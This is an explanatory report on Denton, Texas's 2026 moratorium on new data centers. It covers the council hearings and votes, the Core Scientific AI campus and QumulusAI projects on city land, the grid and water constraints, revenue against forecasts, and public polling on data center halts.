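# Denton's data center moratorium and Core Scientific's search for more land

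## The hearing of September 2026 and the vote that followed

On the evening of Tuesday, 22 September 2026, the City Council of Denton, Texas, held the first of two public hearings on a moratorium on new data centers. A moratorium is a temporary halt during which the city does not accept, process or approve applications for a given kind of development. On 1 December, the council adopted one for 90 days. It does not apply to the two data centers that Denton had already approved, both on city-owned land. Core Scientific, the company behind the larger of the two, was looking for more land when the hearings began.

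### A city with its own electric utility

Denton is the seat of Denton County and lies about 40 miles northwest of Dallas. Many data centers stand along the highway that runs north from Dallas to Richardson and Plano, and some have operated for more than a decade. Recently, more companies have sought to build in the region, and their choice of locations has changed. KERA News' *Tracking data centers* (2026) cites a market report that ranks North Texas first among the primary data center markets, and describes new projects in suburbs and rural communities across the region.

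A data center is a building or campus of computers that store and process data. Those built for AI hold dense racks of specialized chips that run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The operator therefore needs a very large power connection and a large cooling system. Some cooling systems use a lot of water, and the equipment can be loud. Most of the 2026 debate in Denton stemmed from these characteristics.

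Core Scientific's campus can draw up to 391 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts), and the second project, by QumulusAI, up to 20 MW. KERA News' *Denton community members invited to unite against AI data centers* (2026) quotes the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, which told residents that the electricity for the two sites could power 82,000 homes, in a city with 57,000 households. That is about 5 kilowatts a home, roughly what a Texas house draws on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning running. A house draws much less on average over the year, so the comparison does not exaggerate the scale.

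Denton also differs from most of its neighbors in owning its electric utility, Denton Municipal Electric (DME). In much of Texas, residents buy power from competing retailers, and a separate company owns the wires. In Denton, the city sells the power and owns the wires. The council that decides whether a data center may go on a piece of land is therefore also responsible for the utility that has to supply it, and for the two existing projects the city is also the landlord. DME's lines are part of a much larger grid that serves most of the state and is run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). When DME wants to strengthen its high-voltage transmission lines, it takes its plans to ERCOT.

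### How the idea reached the council

The second of Denton's two data centers came before the council in January 2026. The agenda for the 13 January meeting lists a hearing on a specific-use permit, which the council grants or refuses project by project, for a "modular data center" on about four acres (City of Denton, 2026). The council approved the project that month. In *Denton holds first hearing on a data center moratorium*, McPhate (2026) describes residents making their feelings on data centers clear "on and off the campaign trail" from that approval onward. The council's membership then changed, so the council that took up the moratorium inherited both projects from an earlier one.

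Mayor pro tem Nick Stevens, the council member who stands in for the mayor, raised the issue in May, according to The Dallas Focal's *Denton City Council Approves 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). In June, public discussion was still largely about the two projects already under way. Hudspeth, the predecessor of current mayor Chris Watts, acknowledged in the newspaper column *Hudspeth: Denton's two data center projects* (2026) that residents had questions about how the sites would affect the electric and water systems. A staff report of 26 June then covered what a halt would involve. State law would require the city to show a need to prevent a shortage of "essential public facilities," such as water and power services.

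Pressure from outside City Hall continued into the summer. The Democratic Socialists' chapter and another socialist group, Revolutionary Front, called a town hall for 16 July at a city library to discuss the effects of data centers and a possible moratorium or ban. On 3 August, the day before the council met, Governor Greg Abbott announced a statewide audit of data centers.

The council took up the question at a work session, where Charlie Rosendahl, Denton's director of development services, explained the options. His presentation described a moratorium as a temporary pause that would limit new data center development, according to Community Impact, a local news publisher. The council voted four to three to tell staff to go ahead with a moratorium. Suzi Rumohr, Joe Holland and Jill Jester voted against it, according to KERA News' *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council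 weighs stricter development rules*. They wanted staff to work only on amendments to the development code, the city's permanent rules on what owners may build where and to what standard. Stevens, Watts and George Ferrie spoke in favor of pursuing both the moratorium and the amendments. KERA News does not name the fourth member of the majority.

The 4 August vote gave direction to staff but did not halt any projects. Adopting the moratorium would take a supermajority, and only four of the seven council members had voted in favor, so at least one of the three opponents would have to change their vote before December. DME's general manager, Antonio Puente, told the council that data center companies had been in touch but that there was "nothing in the queue."

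### The schedule and the first hearing

On 18 August the council had before it a resolution to open the formal procedure. The agenda of the City of Denton (2026) describes a moratorium on "the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications" for data centers within the city's corporate limits, together with a schedule of notices and hearings. The first hearing took place on the date that staff had proposed at the start of the month, so the council evidently approved the schedule. Staff had drawn up a parallel timetable for the development code, which KERA News reported alongside the dates for the moratorium:

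| Step | Moratorium | Development code amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing | 22 September | 23 September |
| Second hearing | 27 October | 13 October |
| Last step | Vote on adoption, 2 December | In effect, 27 October |

Under this plan, the permanent rules would apply to developers about five weeks before the temporary halt could. The three opponents had made that point in August, and it is awkward for a measure meant to pause data center development while the city writes its rules.

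According to Community Impact, Rosendahl told the council in an August presentation that members would use the hearings to gather residents' views, which would help them decide whether to support a moratorium. Residents attended the first hearing on the evening of 22 September, five weeks before the planned second hearing and ten weeks before a decision.

City staff set out the technical case that month in a presentation and a written report, both of which The Dallas Focal describes. Their main finding was that Denton's high-voltage transmission lines had been running close to their limits before the new developments connected, and that the strain had grown since. DME had proposed to ERCOT $300 million of improvements, but the work would not relieve the problem before 2031. Staff also found that water consumption depends heavily on the type of cooling. They recommended that the city require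 future AI and high-performance computing sites to use closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water and lose little to evaporation.

Staff also reported benefits from the two existing data centers. Both were responsible for their own power and transmission costs, and both bought renewable energy credits to match their annual consumption. They had also brought in money, including more than $3.1 million in property taxes, which Denton shares with the school district and the county. Staff were concerned about future data centers rather than these two. Rosendahl said that DME had no process for handling data center applications that would "ensure that we don't overcommit ourselves to future connections." This complaint is narrower than a general objection to data centers, and a pause of a few months could plausibly help address it.

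Over the year, residents had complained about the constant hum of cooling equipment and environmental harm, as well as the load on the grid and the water supply, according to The Dallas Focal's *Denton Council Unanimously Backs 90-Day Pause on New Data Centers* (2026). Ferrie had told colleagues on 4 August of "160-something emails" from people who wanted a moratorium. The emails don't show what most of the city thought, because people who write to a council member about a proposed halt mostly already care about it. But the number of emails helps explain why the moratorium's supporters kept going with a slow procedure when a faster one was available.

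### The vote of 1 December

Staff had planned the second hearing for 27 October. State law requires two hearings before a city can adopt this kind of moratorium, so the council presumably held the second one, on that date or later, before the December vote.

In August, opponents of a moratorium had cited the governor's audit and the prospect of new code provisions by late October as reasons to do without one. That autumn, the council amended the development code to require closed-loop cooling, one of the main proposals on the parallel track. The statewide pause on data centers that Abbott had ordered ran out in November. On 1 December, Rosendahl told the council that the city still needed further technical standards and rules on the studies that a developer must submit.

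The council adopted the moratorium 6-0 that evening, a day earlier than staff had planned in August. One of the seven members did not vote, and KERA News's account of the meeting, as quoted in the newsletter *IMC NORTH TEXAS REPORT, 12-3-26* (Isom's Morning Coffee, 2026), does not name that member. The August vote to proceed had been 4-3, so if no seat had changed hands since then, at least two of the three members who had opposed proceeding must have voted for the moratorium in December.

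News accounts differ on why the council acted. KERA News cites a shortage of water, electricity and other resources. The Dallas Focal's *Denton Joins Growing North Texas Pushback with 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists utility costs, environmental impact and grid reliability, while the outlet's report on the 6-0 vote puts residents' complaints about noise and environmental harm first. FOX 4's *Denton passes 90-day moratorium on new data center developments* (2026) gives only the moratorium's purpose, which is to let officials set proper regulations to protect the public.

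Texas law accepts a shortage of public facilities as a ground for a moratorium, but noise from cooling fans is not such a shortage. The complaints about noise and the environment explain the politics of the vote more than its legal basis. KERA News's version matches the test that staff had described in June and is probably the closest to the council's formal justification. The Dallas Focal's longer account reports much the same concerns about water, wastewater and electricity capacity, and also cites the inadequacy of the city's existing development rules.

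### What the moratorium covers and how long it lasts

The moratorium extends beyond the city limits, according to the KERA News account in Isom's Morning Coffee. It also covers the areas where Denton holds certificates of convenience and necessity for water and wastewater, and DME's service area. A certificate of convenience and necessity gives a utility the right and the duty to serve a defined territory, which may extend past the city limits. The resolution on the August agenda had covered only the corporate limits, so the council widened the halt at some point in the autumn. Pearce (2026), in *Denton unanimously votes to pause new data center developments*, describes a halt within the city limits alone. KERA News's description is more specific and fits the stated reason better. If the worry is that the city will run short of water or transmission capacity, a data center outside the city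 limits that uses Denton's water or DME's power adds to the problem as much as one inside them.

The 90 days, counted from the day of the vote, end on 1 March 2027. The council can renew the moratorium once, for another 90 days, after holding a further public hearing and explaining why it needs more time. KERA News places that renewal in March, but the 1 March end date leaves almost no time that month, so the council may have to prepare its case in February. The extension would keep the moratorium in place until 30 May 2027. KERA News gave 31 May as the last possible day in its August report, when staff expected adoption on 2 December.

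After an extension, the city may not impose another moratorium on data centers for two years. If those two years run from the end of the halt, Denton could not impose another before the late spring of 2029. The council would therefore have to write any standards it wants in place for the projects of 2027 and 2028 by the end of May 2027.

The council has already dealt with cooling. According to Rosendahl, the remaining work for the 90 days is to set technical standards, list the studies an applicant must supply, and create a procedure for DME to judge a request for power before committing to it. City officials are due to bring back proposed regulations before the moratorium lapses, with an opportunity for residents and developers to comment.

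Until then the city will take no new data center applications. Nothing changes for Core Scientific and QumulusAI at the sites they already lease. Core Scientific was close to finishing construction in September, and work on QumulusAI's smaller project was about to start. The effect on anything Core Scientific might build on additional land is less clear. A data center on a new site would ordinarily need a new application, and the exemption covers the two approved projects, not the companies that run them. If Core Scientific found land within the area of the halt, it would presumably have to wait like any other developer.

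## The two data centers on city land and Core Scientific's search for more

Core Scientific had asked Denton for more land twice before 2026, in August and November 2024. Both times, the council enlarged the site and rewrote the company's power contract. Those votes turned a bitcoin mine into an AI campus and set most of the terms on which the city now earns money from it.

### A bitcoin mine becomes an AI campus

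Austin-based Core Scientific builds and runs data centers. For years its main business was mining bitcoin, or running specialized computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger and earn new coins when they win. No customers depend on a mine's computers staying on, so the company can switch them off whenever the electricity costs more than the coins are worth.

Core Scientific came to Denton in 2021. Its site is on Jim Christal Road, beside the city's gas-fired power plant, the Denton Energy Center. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record shows work starting in October 2021 on a guard station for a "new multi-building data center site" and lists the City of Denton as owner. The mine opened in 2022, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*, an entry in an industry database.

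Core Scientific then went through bankruptcy, emerging in early 2024. It remained Denton's tenant, and a City of Denton (2023) agenda lists a first amendment to its lease in August 2023. A year later, council member Paul Meltzer asked what would happen if the company went bankrupt again. KERA News' *Core Scientific gets approval to bring high-powered computing for AI to Denton* reports the answer from Terry Naulty, DME's assistant general manager: the company had paid everything it owed the first time, and DME held enough of its cash as collateral to protect residents. For the AI operation, DME had also secured the right to bill every two weeks instead of monthly and to cut off power immediately. These measures protect the city against unpaid electricity bills but would not replace the tax revenue if the campus closed.

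Meltzer's question came up at the 20 August 2024 meeting, when the council voted 5-0, with two members absent, to let Core Scientific use its two largest buildings, both still under construction, for AI. The council also added 2.1 acres to the lease for 22 backup generators and 60 heat exchangers. The company needed this equipment because AI computing runs continuously and requires air conditioning "at all times," as Naulty put it, while outside air had been enough to cool the mining machines.

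The company proposed a larger plan three months later. On 19 November 2024, the council unanimously approved changes that would end mining in Denton and devote the entire campus to AI.

### The deal of November 2024

The council changed both the power purchase agreement, under which the data center buys electricity through DME, and the lease that day. The City of Denton (2024) listed the lease change on the agenda as a third amendment. Core Scientific announced that its land would grow from about 31 acres to about 78 and its access to power from 297 MW to 394 MW. Bailey (2026), writing for Community Impact, gives 294 MW as the earlier figure, and city staff now put the campus at 79 acres and 391 MW. These differences are about one percent and do not affect the Denton debate.

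Accounts of the added land vary more. KERA News' *Goodbye, crypto; hello, AI* reports 42.9 acres for the data center and an office complex, plus 6.7 acres connected with a planned waste transfer station. Carlisle, of the property news service CoStar, counts the 6.7 acres as part of the 42.9. Baxtel gives 47.9 acres, the only figure of these that brings a 31-acre site to 79 acres.

The power allowance rose by about a third, far less than the land area did, but the type of demand changed. The mine could cut its consumption when wholesale prices rose. The AI campus is a firm load, meaning that DME serves it at all times and its demand does not fall when power becomes expensive, so the same number of megawatts puts more strain on the grid.

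Core Scientific pays about $54,000 a month in rent, or roughly $650,000 a year. If the rent covers the whole campus, it comes to about $685 an acre each month. The city also let the company use 12.6 acres for construction for 48 months, at $5,280 a month.

The one-time payment of about $5 million arose from the waste transfer station that the city planned to build next to the campus. Core Scientific first proposed a land swap, which would have moved the station elsewhere and given the data center an unbroken site. The swap fell through for economic reasons, according to DME's spokesperson, Stuart Birdseye. The city instead agreed to fit the station onto a smaller parcel and lease part of the original one to the company. In return, the company agreed to pay for the city's estimated loss of value, along with $60,000 for redesigning the station. The payment, which the City of Denton (2024) listed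 as an "Agreement for Value Loss Consideration," is compensation, separate from rent and tax.

Core Scientific also pays for the work of connecting the campus to the grid. This includes two new substations on the site, according to the American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned utilities such as DME. KERA News reports that it also includes a significant rerouting of transmission lines. Birdseye told Bailey that the company also owes a base charge, on top of its own power and transmission costs. It is less clear from these descriptions who pays to strengthen DME's lines beyond the site. In 2024, DME told the council that it could not power the last phase of the campus until it had dealt with overloads on its transmission system.

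Core Scientific did not ask Denton for any tax incentives. Birdseye said that city land loses its property tax exemption when a private company leases it, and that Core Scientific would also owe tax on equipment such as computers and generators.

It did seek help from the state, which offers large data centers relief from sales tax on equipment and electricity. *Data Centers in Texas*, the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' register of such projects, lists a "Denton Data Center" with an effective date of 19 September 2024, between the two council votes. Because the relief applies to sales tax, it does not reduce property tax, the main revenue Denton hopes to receive.

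### CoreWeave and the state of construction

The AI chips in Denton belong to CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power to AI developers. Core Scientific provides the buildings, electricity and cooling, an arrangement called colocation. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks the campus through satellite images and company disclosures. Its *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) puts CoreWeave's contract at 260 MW and names OpenAI as the likely user of the chips.

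Core Scientific's shareholders rejected a takeover by CoreWeave in October 2025, according to Baxtel, so the two companies remain separate. Denton's lease and power contract are therefore with Core Scientific, while CoreWeave owns the most valuable taxable equipment on the site.

The conversion began in November 2024. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) describes a $635 million project to turn the mining buildings into data centers and add an office building. The first 8 MW of AI computing went live at the end of May 2025. According to Epoch AI, three buildings were using 67 MW by the end of 2025, and seven were using about 262 MW by early July 2026, when no construction work was visible.

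In August 2026, the company registered a $110 million fit-out of an eighth building, an existing structure called Building A. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) gives a start date of 1 September 2026 and a completion date of 31 May 2027. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 282 MW at that point.

This is 109 MW less than the 391 MW that Core Scientific can draw, but the company may not have that much to spare. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the computers, not cooling or electrical losses, which are highest on hot afternoons. Some of the difference may be unused capacity, though probably not enough for another campus of similar size.

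### The search for more land

Core Scientific therefore had little left to fit out in Denton when the moratorium hearings began. McPhate reported on 24 September, two days after the first hearing, that the company was looking for more land. It remains unclear how many acres the company wanted, who owned them, what it planned to put there and how the city responded. The Building A filing from the previous month covers the interior of a building on the existing site, so it gives no details of the land search.

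Core Scientific probably needs more sites with power because its colocation business is growing. Baxtel reports that the company plans to stop mining bitcoin by the end of 2026 and operate only as a colocation provider from 2027. It was billing customers for 485 MW at the end of September, up from 395 MW three months earlier. It also has options outside Denton, including a campus it is developing in Hunt County, east of Dallas. Brittany Sotelo, Denton's director of economic development, told Bailey in the spring that officials were not actively recruiting data centers, and that data center companies would go elsewhere if the city had no suitable site.

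Whether the moratorium applies to the land depends first on where the land is. The moratorium would almost certainly cover land next to the existing campus, the natural place for an expansion, but it would not cover a site farther out that gets its power and water from other suppliers.

The moratorium's effect also depends on how Core Scientific would use the land. A new data hall would have to wait, but the 2.1 acres the company added in August 2024 were for generators and cooling equipment. It could argue that a similar request is part of the campus the council has already approved and is therefore exempt. City staff could equally treat the request as new data center development. The reported terms of the moratorium do not settle which interpretation is correct.

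If the city owns the land, Core Scientific would also need another lease amendment and another council vote. The moratorium does not obviously rule that out, because the resolution on the August agenda (City of Denton, 2026) concerned applications to develop data centers, and a lease is not one. In principle, the council could lease the company more land during the halt and leave the application for later, though this would seem at odds with the 6-0 vote to pause. The company could buy or lease private land without asking the council and would need the city's approval only when it wanted to build.

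In either case the company would need electricity as well as land, and DME has told the council that it has little room for another large customer.

### QumulusAI's smaller project

QumulusAI, which rents out computing power for AI, plans a data center of up to 20 MW, about a twentieth of Core Scientific's allowance. The site is 4 acres of city land beside DME's RD Wells substation, less than two miles from Core Scientific. The data center would have up to eight modular units, which Baxtel calls pods. The company expects to start operating in 2028. According to Bailey, it has secured $500 million for the project from Permian Labs, a financial technology company.

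News reports give two dates for the council's approval because the council voted on the project twice. Community Impact's *Data centers rise in Denton* (2026) reports that the council approved the lease and power purchase agreement on 6 August 2024. That vote made QumulusAI a tenant and a power customer. The lease, between the City of Denton (2024) and SPRE Denton TX, LLC, took effect on 1 September that year. In January 2026, the council approved the specific-use permit, which allowed QumulusAI to use the land for a data center. The city named SPRE Denton TX as the agent in its notice for the January hearing, so the permit and the lease belong to the same project.

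The project's purpose is unclear. KERA News describes QumulusAI as primarily an AI cloud company, while The Dallas Focal reports that the facility is designed for cryptocurrency mining. The lease describes a "high efficiency computing center," and the City of Denton's January agenda lists the permit as one for a "Modular Data Center." Either term could describe an AI or a mining facility.

AI is the more likely use, given what QumulusAI sells, but the center may have been designed at first for mining, which could explain The Dallas Focal's account. Core Scientific has already switched from mining to AI nearby. The use would matter to DME because a mine can shut down when power is short, although the effect would be small at 20 MW. The city also has some say as landlord because the lease limits the tenant to business purposes that the city authorizes "in its sole discretion." But those purposes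 already include running the computing center, so the clause may not give the city much control over what the computers do.

QumulusAI pays $1,680 a month, or about $20,000 a year. Its monthly rent is around $420 an acre, well below Core Scientific's rate, and rises with consumer prices at the start of the sixth year. The lease runs for ten "contract years," starting the January after the first phase of the city's power connection enters service. If that phase enters service in 2028, the term would end in December 2038. The lease ends automatically if the power purchase agreement ends.

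The city's stated reason for signing helps explain the low rent. According to the lease, the project serves a public purpose because it increases electricity sales and the resulting payments to the city. Community Impact puts the expected amounts at $4.8 million in franchise fees for the city and five-year net income of $2.5 million for DME.

### Revenue so far against the forecasts

Denton's largest forecast was for property tax. When the council approved the Core Scientific expansion, the city predicted it would receive $194 million over the first ten years after the campus was complete, or $19.4 million a year. According to the American Public Power Association, the city estimated the net benefit to all of Denton's taxing bodies at more than $430 million over ten years. The forecast assumed a $6.1 billion investment in the property.

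City staff reported the actual receipts in August 2026. QumulusAI had not yet started building, so nearly all the money must have come from Core Scientific's site. The table below averages the receipts over four and a half years, from the start of 2022, the year the mine opened, to mid-2026. The staff figures reported by KERA News have no start date, so the averages are approximate.

| Source of revenue | Received by August 2026 | Average per year | Forecast or contracted per year |
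|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax, city | About $780,000 | About $170,000 | $19.4 million |
| Property tax, city, school district and county combined | More than $3.1 million | About $690,000 | $43 million (net benefit to all taxing bodies) |
| Sales tax, city | About $475,000 | About $110,000 | — |
| Franchise fees and related utility revenue, city | More than $8.8 million | About $2 million | — |
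| Rent, city | More than $2 million | About $440,000 | About $670,000 |

The city's own property tax receipts have averaged less than one percent of the forecast. The forecast's ten-year period has not started, so the low receipts do not show that the forecast was wrong. The city expected final build-out in 2027, and most of the site's taxable value was added only in the past year.

The delay comes from how Texas taxes property. Appraisers generally value a site and its equipment as they stand on 1 January, and the tax is due about a year later. On 1 January 2025, Core Scientific had only begun to convert the mining buildings, and no AI computing was running. Epoch AI estimates that the AI facilities in operation had cost about $2.5 billion by the end of 2025 and $9.9 billion by July 2026. The chips that CoreWeave installed in the first half of 2026 will therefore first enter the January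 2027 valuation.

City staff described the same timing to the council. They expected servers and other hardware "to become a major new revenue source" in fiscal year 2026-27, when the tax on the January 2026 valuation comes in. The following year should bring considerably more. If Building A opens on schedule in May 2027, the first tax on the finished campus will fall due in January 2029. Former mayor Gerard Hudspeth also described the delay, telling Bailey that the revenue is "almost retroactive." He expected the city to spend it on individual projects and one-time purchases, such as a fire truck.

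That is a sensible way to use this income, because it may not be steady. AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, which reduces their taxable value. Receipts could peak within the first few years and then decline unless CoreWeave replaces its equipment. An average of $19.4 million a year would not show such a pattern.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The city's $780,000 is about a quarter of the property tax that the three public bodies have received, but its forecast $194 million is 45 percent of the $430 million total. If the city's share stayed at a quarter, $194 million for Denton would imply around $770 million for all three. The $430 million is a net figure, so the city may have subtracted costs or losses elsewhere. Until the calculation is clear, the two numbers are best read separately.

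The $8.8 million from electricity makes up nearly three quarters of the roughly $12 million that the city itself has received so far. It consists of franchise fees, which a utility pays a city for using its streets and other public land, and a return on investment that DME passes to the city as its owner. Both depend on electricity sales, so the city began receiving them when the mine started operating, without waiting for servers or appraisals. They should also grow as the AI campus uses more power around the clock.

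The $2 million in rent is consistent with the contracts. At $54,000 a month, Core Scientific would have paid about $1.1 million between December 2024 and July 2026, and rent on the smaller site in earlier years could account for the rest. The list of receipts published by KERA News does not include the one-time payment of $5 million. If the company has paid it, the city's total so far is closer to $17 million.

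There is less evidence on jobs. DME officials told the council in 2024 that the AI campus would bring 130 to 300 jobs on site. The city's later announcement gave only the upper figure, 300, and added more than 200 jobs at other businesses that would support the operation. According to Carlisle, the tenant would employ the on-site workers at average salaries of $70,000 to $75,000. The yearly payroll would then be between $9 million and $22.5 million. KERA News's report on the August receipts did not say how many people work there. The state's register does not establish the number either, because a data center can qualify for the basic sales tax relief with only 20 employees.

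## What each side wanted

By August 2026, all seven members of the Denton council wanted stricter rules for data centers, but they disagreed over whether to stop taking applications while staff wrote them. Outside the council, several local groups wanted to keep AI data centers out of the city, while the officials and companies behind the two existing projects saw large electricity customers as good for Denton.

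### Pausing while the city writes the rules

Stevens, who won his seat in May, at first asked his colleagues only for a discussion. He said in June that they needed the facts to see "what, if anything, there is we can do." Watts had already mentioned a moratorium while campaigning for mayor. By 4 August, Stevens, Watts and Ferrie wanted the council to pursue a moratorium and amend the development code at the same time.

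Supporters of the moratorium first argued that it would give staff time to write new rules while preventing developers from applying under the old ones. Stevens said the council would not use the pause to "sit around for six months and do nothing," according to KERA News. Ferrie called the two measures "avenues of protection" for residents.

A halt disrupts developers least when none are waiting, so this argument may hold even though Puente reported that DME had no data center requests in its queue. Seven weeks later, McPhate reported that Core Scientific was looking for land.

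State law requires hearings for both a moratorium and code amendments, and Watts argued that pursuing both would give residents more chances to speak. He called this "public opinion track" the most important aspect of the decision. The extra hearings would be about whether to pause, though, and a resident who cares about noise limits or cooling systems would gain more from a hearing on the code amendments.

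Stevens and Ferrie also said they were doing what residents had asked for. Ferrie pointed to his 160 or so emails. Stevens said the community had been very clear and that he would "take their cue." The day before the August meeting, he had written on social media that "nearly 70% of Americans support a moratorium on data centers."

### The poll behind "nearly 70%"

KERA News quotes the claim without naming a poll. The closest match is a Gallup survey from 2 to 18 March 2026. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their local area, and barely a quarter were in favor. Of all Americans, 48 percent were strongly opposed. But Gallup asked only about local construction, and someone can object to a nearby data center without wanting a moratorium that halts construction everywhere.

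In a poll by Embold Research for Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, more than seven in ten respondents opposed new data centers near where they live. Support for a nationwide halt was probably lower, since Heatmap describes it only as "a majority."

Three other national polls asked about a halt and published exact figures. Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI labs and startups, conducted one, as reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The firm surveyed nearly 7,000 Americans, according to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026). Caltech researchers conducted another in March, surveying 2,187 people through YouGov. The third is *Data Center National Polling* (2026) from ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, for which Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters from 17 to 19 July.

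| Poll | Subject of the question | For a halt | Against | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milltown Partners, reported by Axios | A moratorium on building new data centers | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| Caltech | A national ban on data centers | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| ARI | A choice between a moratorium and "clear rules" | 23% | 57% (chose rules) | 21% |

None of these results is close to 70 percent. Supporters of a halt outnumber opponents in the first two polls, making up 75 percent of those who took a side in the Milltown poll and 64 percent in Caltech's. But more than a third of respondents in each poll took no side.

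ARI's question comes closest to the choice before the Denton council, and its result favors Rumohr's position over Stevens's. But the wording helped the rules option. ARI described the rules as including "protections against higher bills," while it said the moratorium would halt "all new data centers" and did not mention an end date. Stevens was also proposing both rules and a moratorium, a combination respondents could not choose. The full results of the same survey, in ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026), show that 73 percent supported a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that would give local voters a say in the process and the right to know the public costs.

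In an Oregon poll that came closer to Stevens's number, two-thirds of voters supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers, VanderHart (2026) reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting. However, that article appeared the day after Stevens's post, and the poll covered only one state.

Stevens, or whoever he got the figure from, most likely took a poll result about data centers near people's homes and applied it to a moratorium. He was right that many Americans are wary of data centers, but the national polls do not show that seven in ten want a moratorium, and they do not measure opinion in Denton specifically.

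### Writing permanent rules without a pause

Rumohr, Holland and Jester directed staff to work on amendments that would require every data center to get a specific-use permit and restrict where data centers could be built. Rumohr and Holland also said they supported mandatory closed-loop cooling.

Rumohr had also heard from residents, but she said she was hearing "urgency around long-term, permanent, meaningful changes" and that the council should spend its meetings on those. Unlike a moratorium, which expires after a few months, a zoning rule binds every later applicant until a council repeals it.

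Opponents of a moratorium also objected to the timing, because staff expected the code amendments to take effect before the council could vote on one. A moratorium would take up staff time and council meetings, because a 2025 state law had made the procedure long and cumbersome. Abbott's audit was another reason they opposed it.

The timing argument was strong in August but looks weaker in hindsight, because the faster route had produced only some of the rules by December.

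At least two of the three opponents apparently voted for the moratorium in December. Their reasons remain unclear, but most of their objections no longer applied. The council had already held the hearings, so voting against the moratorium would not have saved meeting time. The closed-loop requirement was in place, so the moratorium no longer diverted attention from it. Abbott's statewide pause had expired in November.

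The Dallas Focal reports that council members presented the moratorium as a timeout, not a rejection of the industry. A member who had wanted permanent rules could support a timeout, especially since staff were asking for more time to finish those rules. Public pressure may also have influenced members. A member who believed in August that the procedure was a poor use of time could still see no reason in December to discard the result.

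### Keeping AI data centers out

The local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA Denton) and Revolutionary Front wanted more than a pause of a few months. The groups said they aimed to "drive AI out of our community," according to KERA News. Laura Coate, the chapter's co-chair, said the groups' July town hall would bring residents together against AI data centers and an "AI drone factory." The groups had formed a working group with Cooperation Denton, a social ecology organization, and the Denton County Green Party.

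The council had already approved the two existing projects, so the groups argued for a moratorium because of others that might come later. Riley Quinn, who belongs to both DSA Denton and Revolutionary Front, said the city needed one because more proposals would follow. This was a reasonable expectation, since a Texas Tribune count in late June found plans for 86 data centers in North Texas.

Besides electricity use, DSA Denton objected to noise from diesel generators, ventilation and cooling fans, and to the millions of gallons of water needed to fill the cooling systems. The chapter also said that the sites' carbon dioxide emissions would "nullify Denton's sustainability efforts." It compared the power for the two sites with that of 495 stores of the Texas supermarket chain H-E-B.

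Other residents worried about relying on such large customers. Shaun Treat told Community Impact in April that data centers attract cities with promises of jobs and tax revenue, but that there is "zero backup plan" if water and energy run short. He cited the grid failure during Winter Storm Uri in 2021. Treat did not call for a ban in that interview, but his concern is a problem for anyone who relies on revenue forecasts, because an estimate of average yearly income leaves out a rare event that could cost residents far more than a good year brings in.

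Coate said that a moratorium was "what we as a community want." Some evidence supports this, since Watts had spoken of a moratorium during his winning campaign and Ferrie received many emails. But voters choose a mayor for many reasons, and people can support a temporary halt without wanting to drive AI out of Denton. The Dallas Focal describes residents and advocates at the time of the December vote as pushing for stronger long-term regulations, a goal that most of the council shared.

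The moratorium could not have given the groups what they wanted, because it can last 180 days at most and exempts the two sites that first drew the protests. A lasting ban would have to come through zoning, as in San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio that no longer permits data centers in any zoning district.

### Keeping the door open

The earlier council approved both projects because it expected them to bring in money without raising other customers' bills. In August 2024, Naulty described Core Scientific's move into AI as "about a billion-dollar investment into the community," with correspondingly high tax revenue. Puente told Community Impact that city staff had described the possible economic benefits of data centers in a 2020 economic plan, the year before Core Scientific arrived.

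Hudspeth defended the two projects in June in *Denton's two data center projects* (2026), his last column as mayor. He wrote that both companies would pay DME for all their energy, including their full power demand and the cost of delivery, and that DME would handle their usage separately from ordinary residential and commercial accounts. ERCOT must review any project that expects to use more than 75 MW, and it had approved Core Scientific's project, the only one of the two above that threshold.

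On water, Hudspeth used the same kind of comparison as DSA Denton, with the opposite effect. He noted that a large grocery store uses between 3 and 5 million gallons a year. The two data centers together would need about 5.44 million gallons for their initial fill and testing, or about as much as one or two stores use annually. Both comparisons can be accurate, since DSA Denton chose the resource that data centers use most heavily and Hudspeth chose one that these two use sparingly.

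Large customers can also lower other customers' bills. A utility has to pay for its lines, substations and staff however much electricity it sells, so other customers pay less if a large customer covers the costs it causes and contributes toward these fixed costs. Core Scientific's contract is consistent with this, since the company owes a base charge on top of its power and transmission costs. Birdseye told Bailey that this charge would later move to a publicly available rate, which should make it easier for residents to check what the company pays.

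The argument only works while the network has spare capacity. A new customer that requires new transmission lines adds to the fixed costs instead of sharing the existing ones, and the benefit to residents depends on who pays for the lines. DME supported Core Scientific's expansion in 2024, but in August 2026 Puente told the council that anything above 75 MW "is likely beyond the capacity that we have today." By then, DME was defending its existing customers but not arguing for another of the same size.

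The companies made their case mainly by describing their projects. Core Scientific expected $1.2 billion in contracted revenue from its Denton expansion. Its chief executive praised the "strong support" of city staff and community members and looked forward to continuing the partnership, as Mark Smith reported in the Cross Timbers Gazette. Spencer Smith, QumulusAI's director of engineering, told the planning and zoning commission in December 2025 that the company's cooling system would be much quieter than traditional ones and use no water.

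Neither company had much reason to fight a moratorium that exempted its existing site. But Core Scientific was looking for more land, so it had a stake in the rules that would follow.

### Where they part

On electricity, Hudspeth relied on ERCOT's approval of Core Scientific, while Rosendahl told the council in August that the transmission system was "already running at or near our capacity." Both can be right, because the grid may have had room for Core Scientific but little left for anyone else. Smaller projects are a harder case, because a 20 MW site like QumulusAI's falls below both ERCOT's review threshold and Puente's limit, but four such sites would add up to 80 MW. DME itself would have to track the total, and in December it still had no procedure for doing so.

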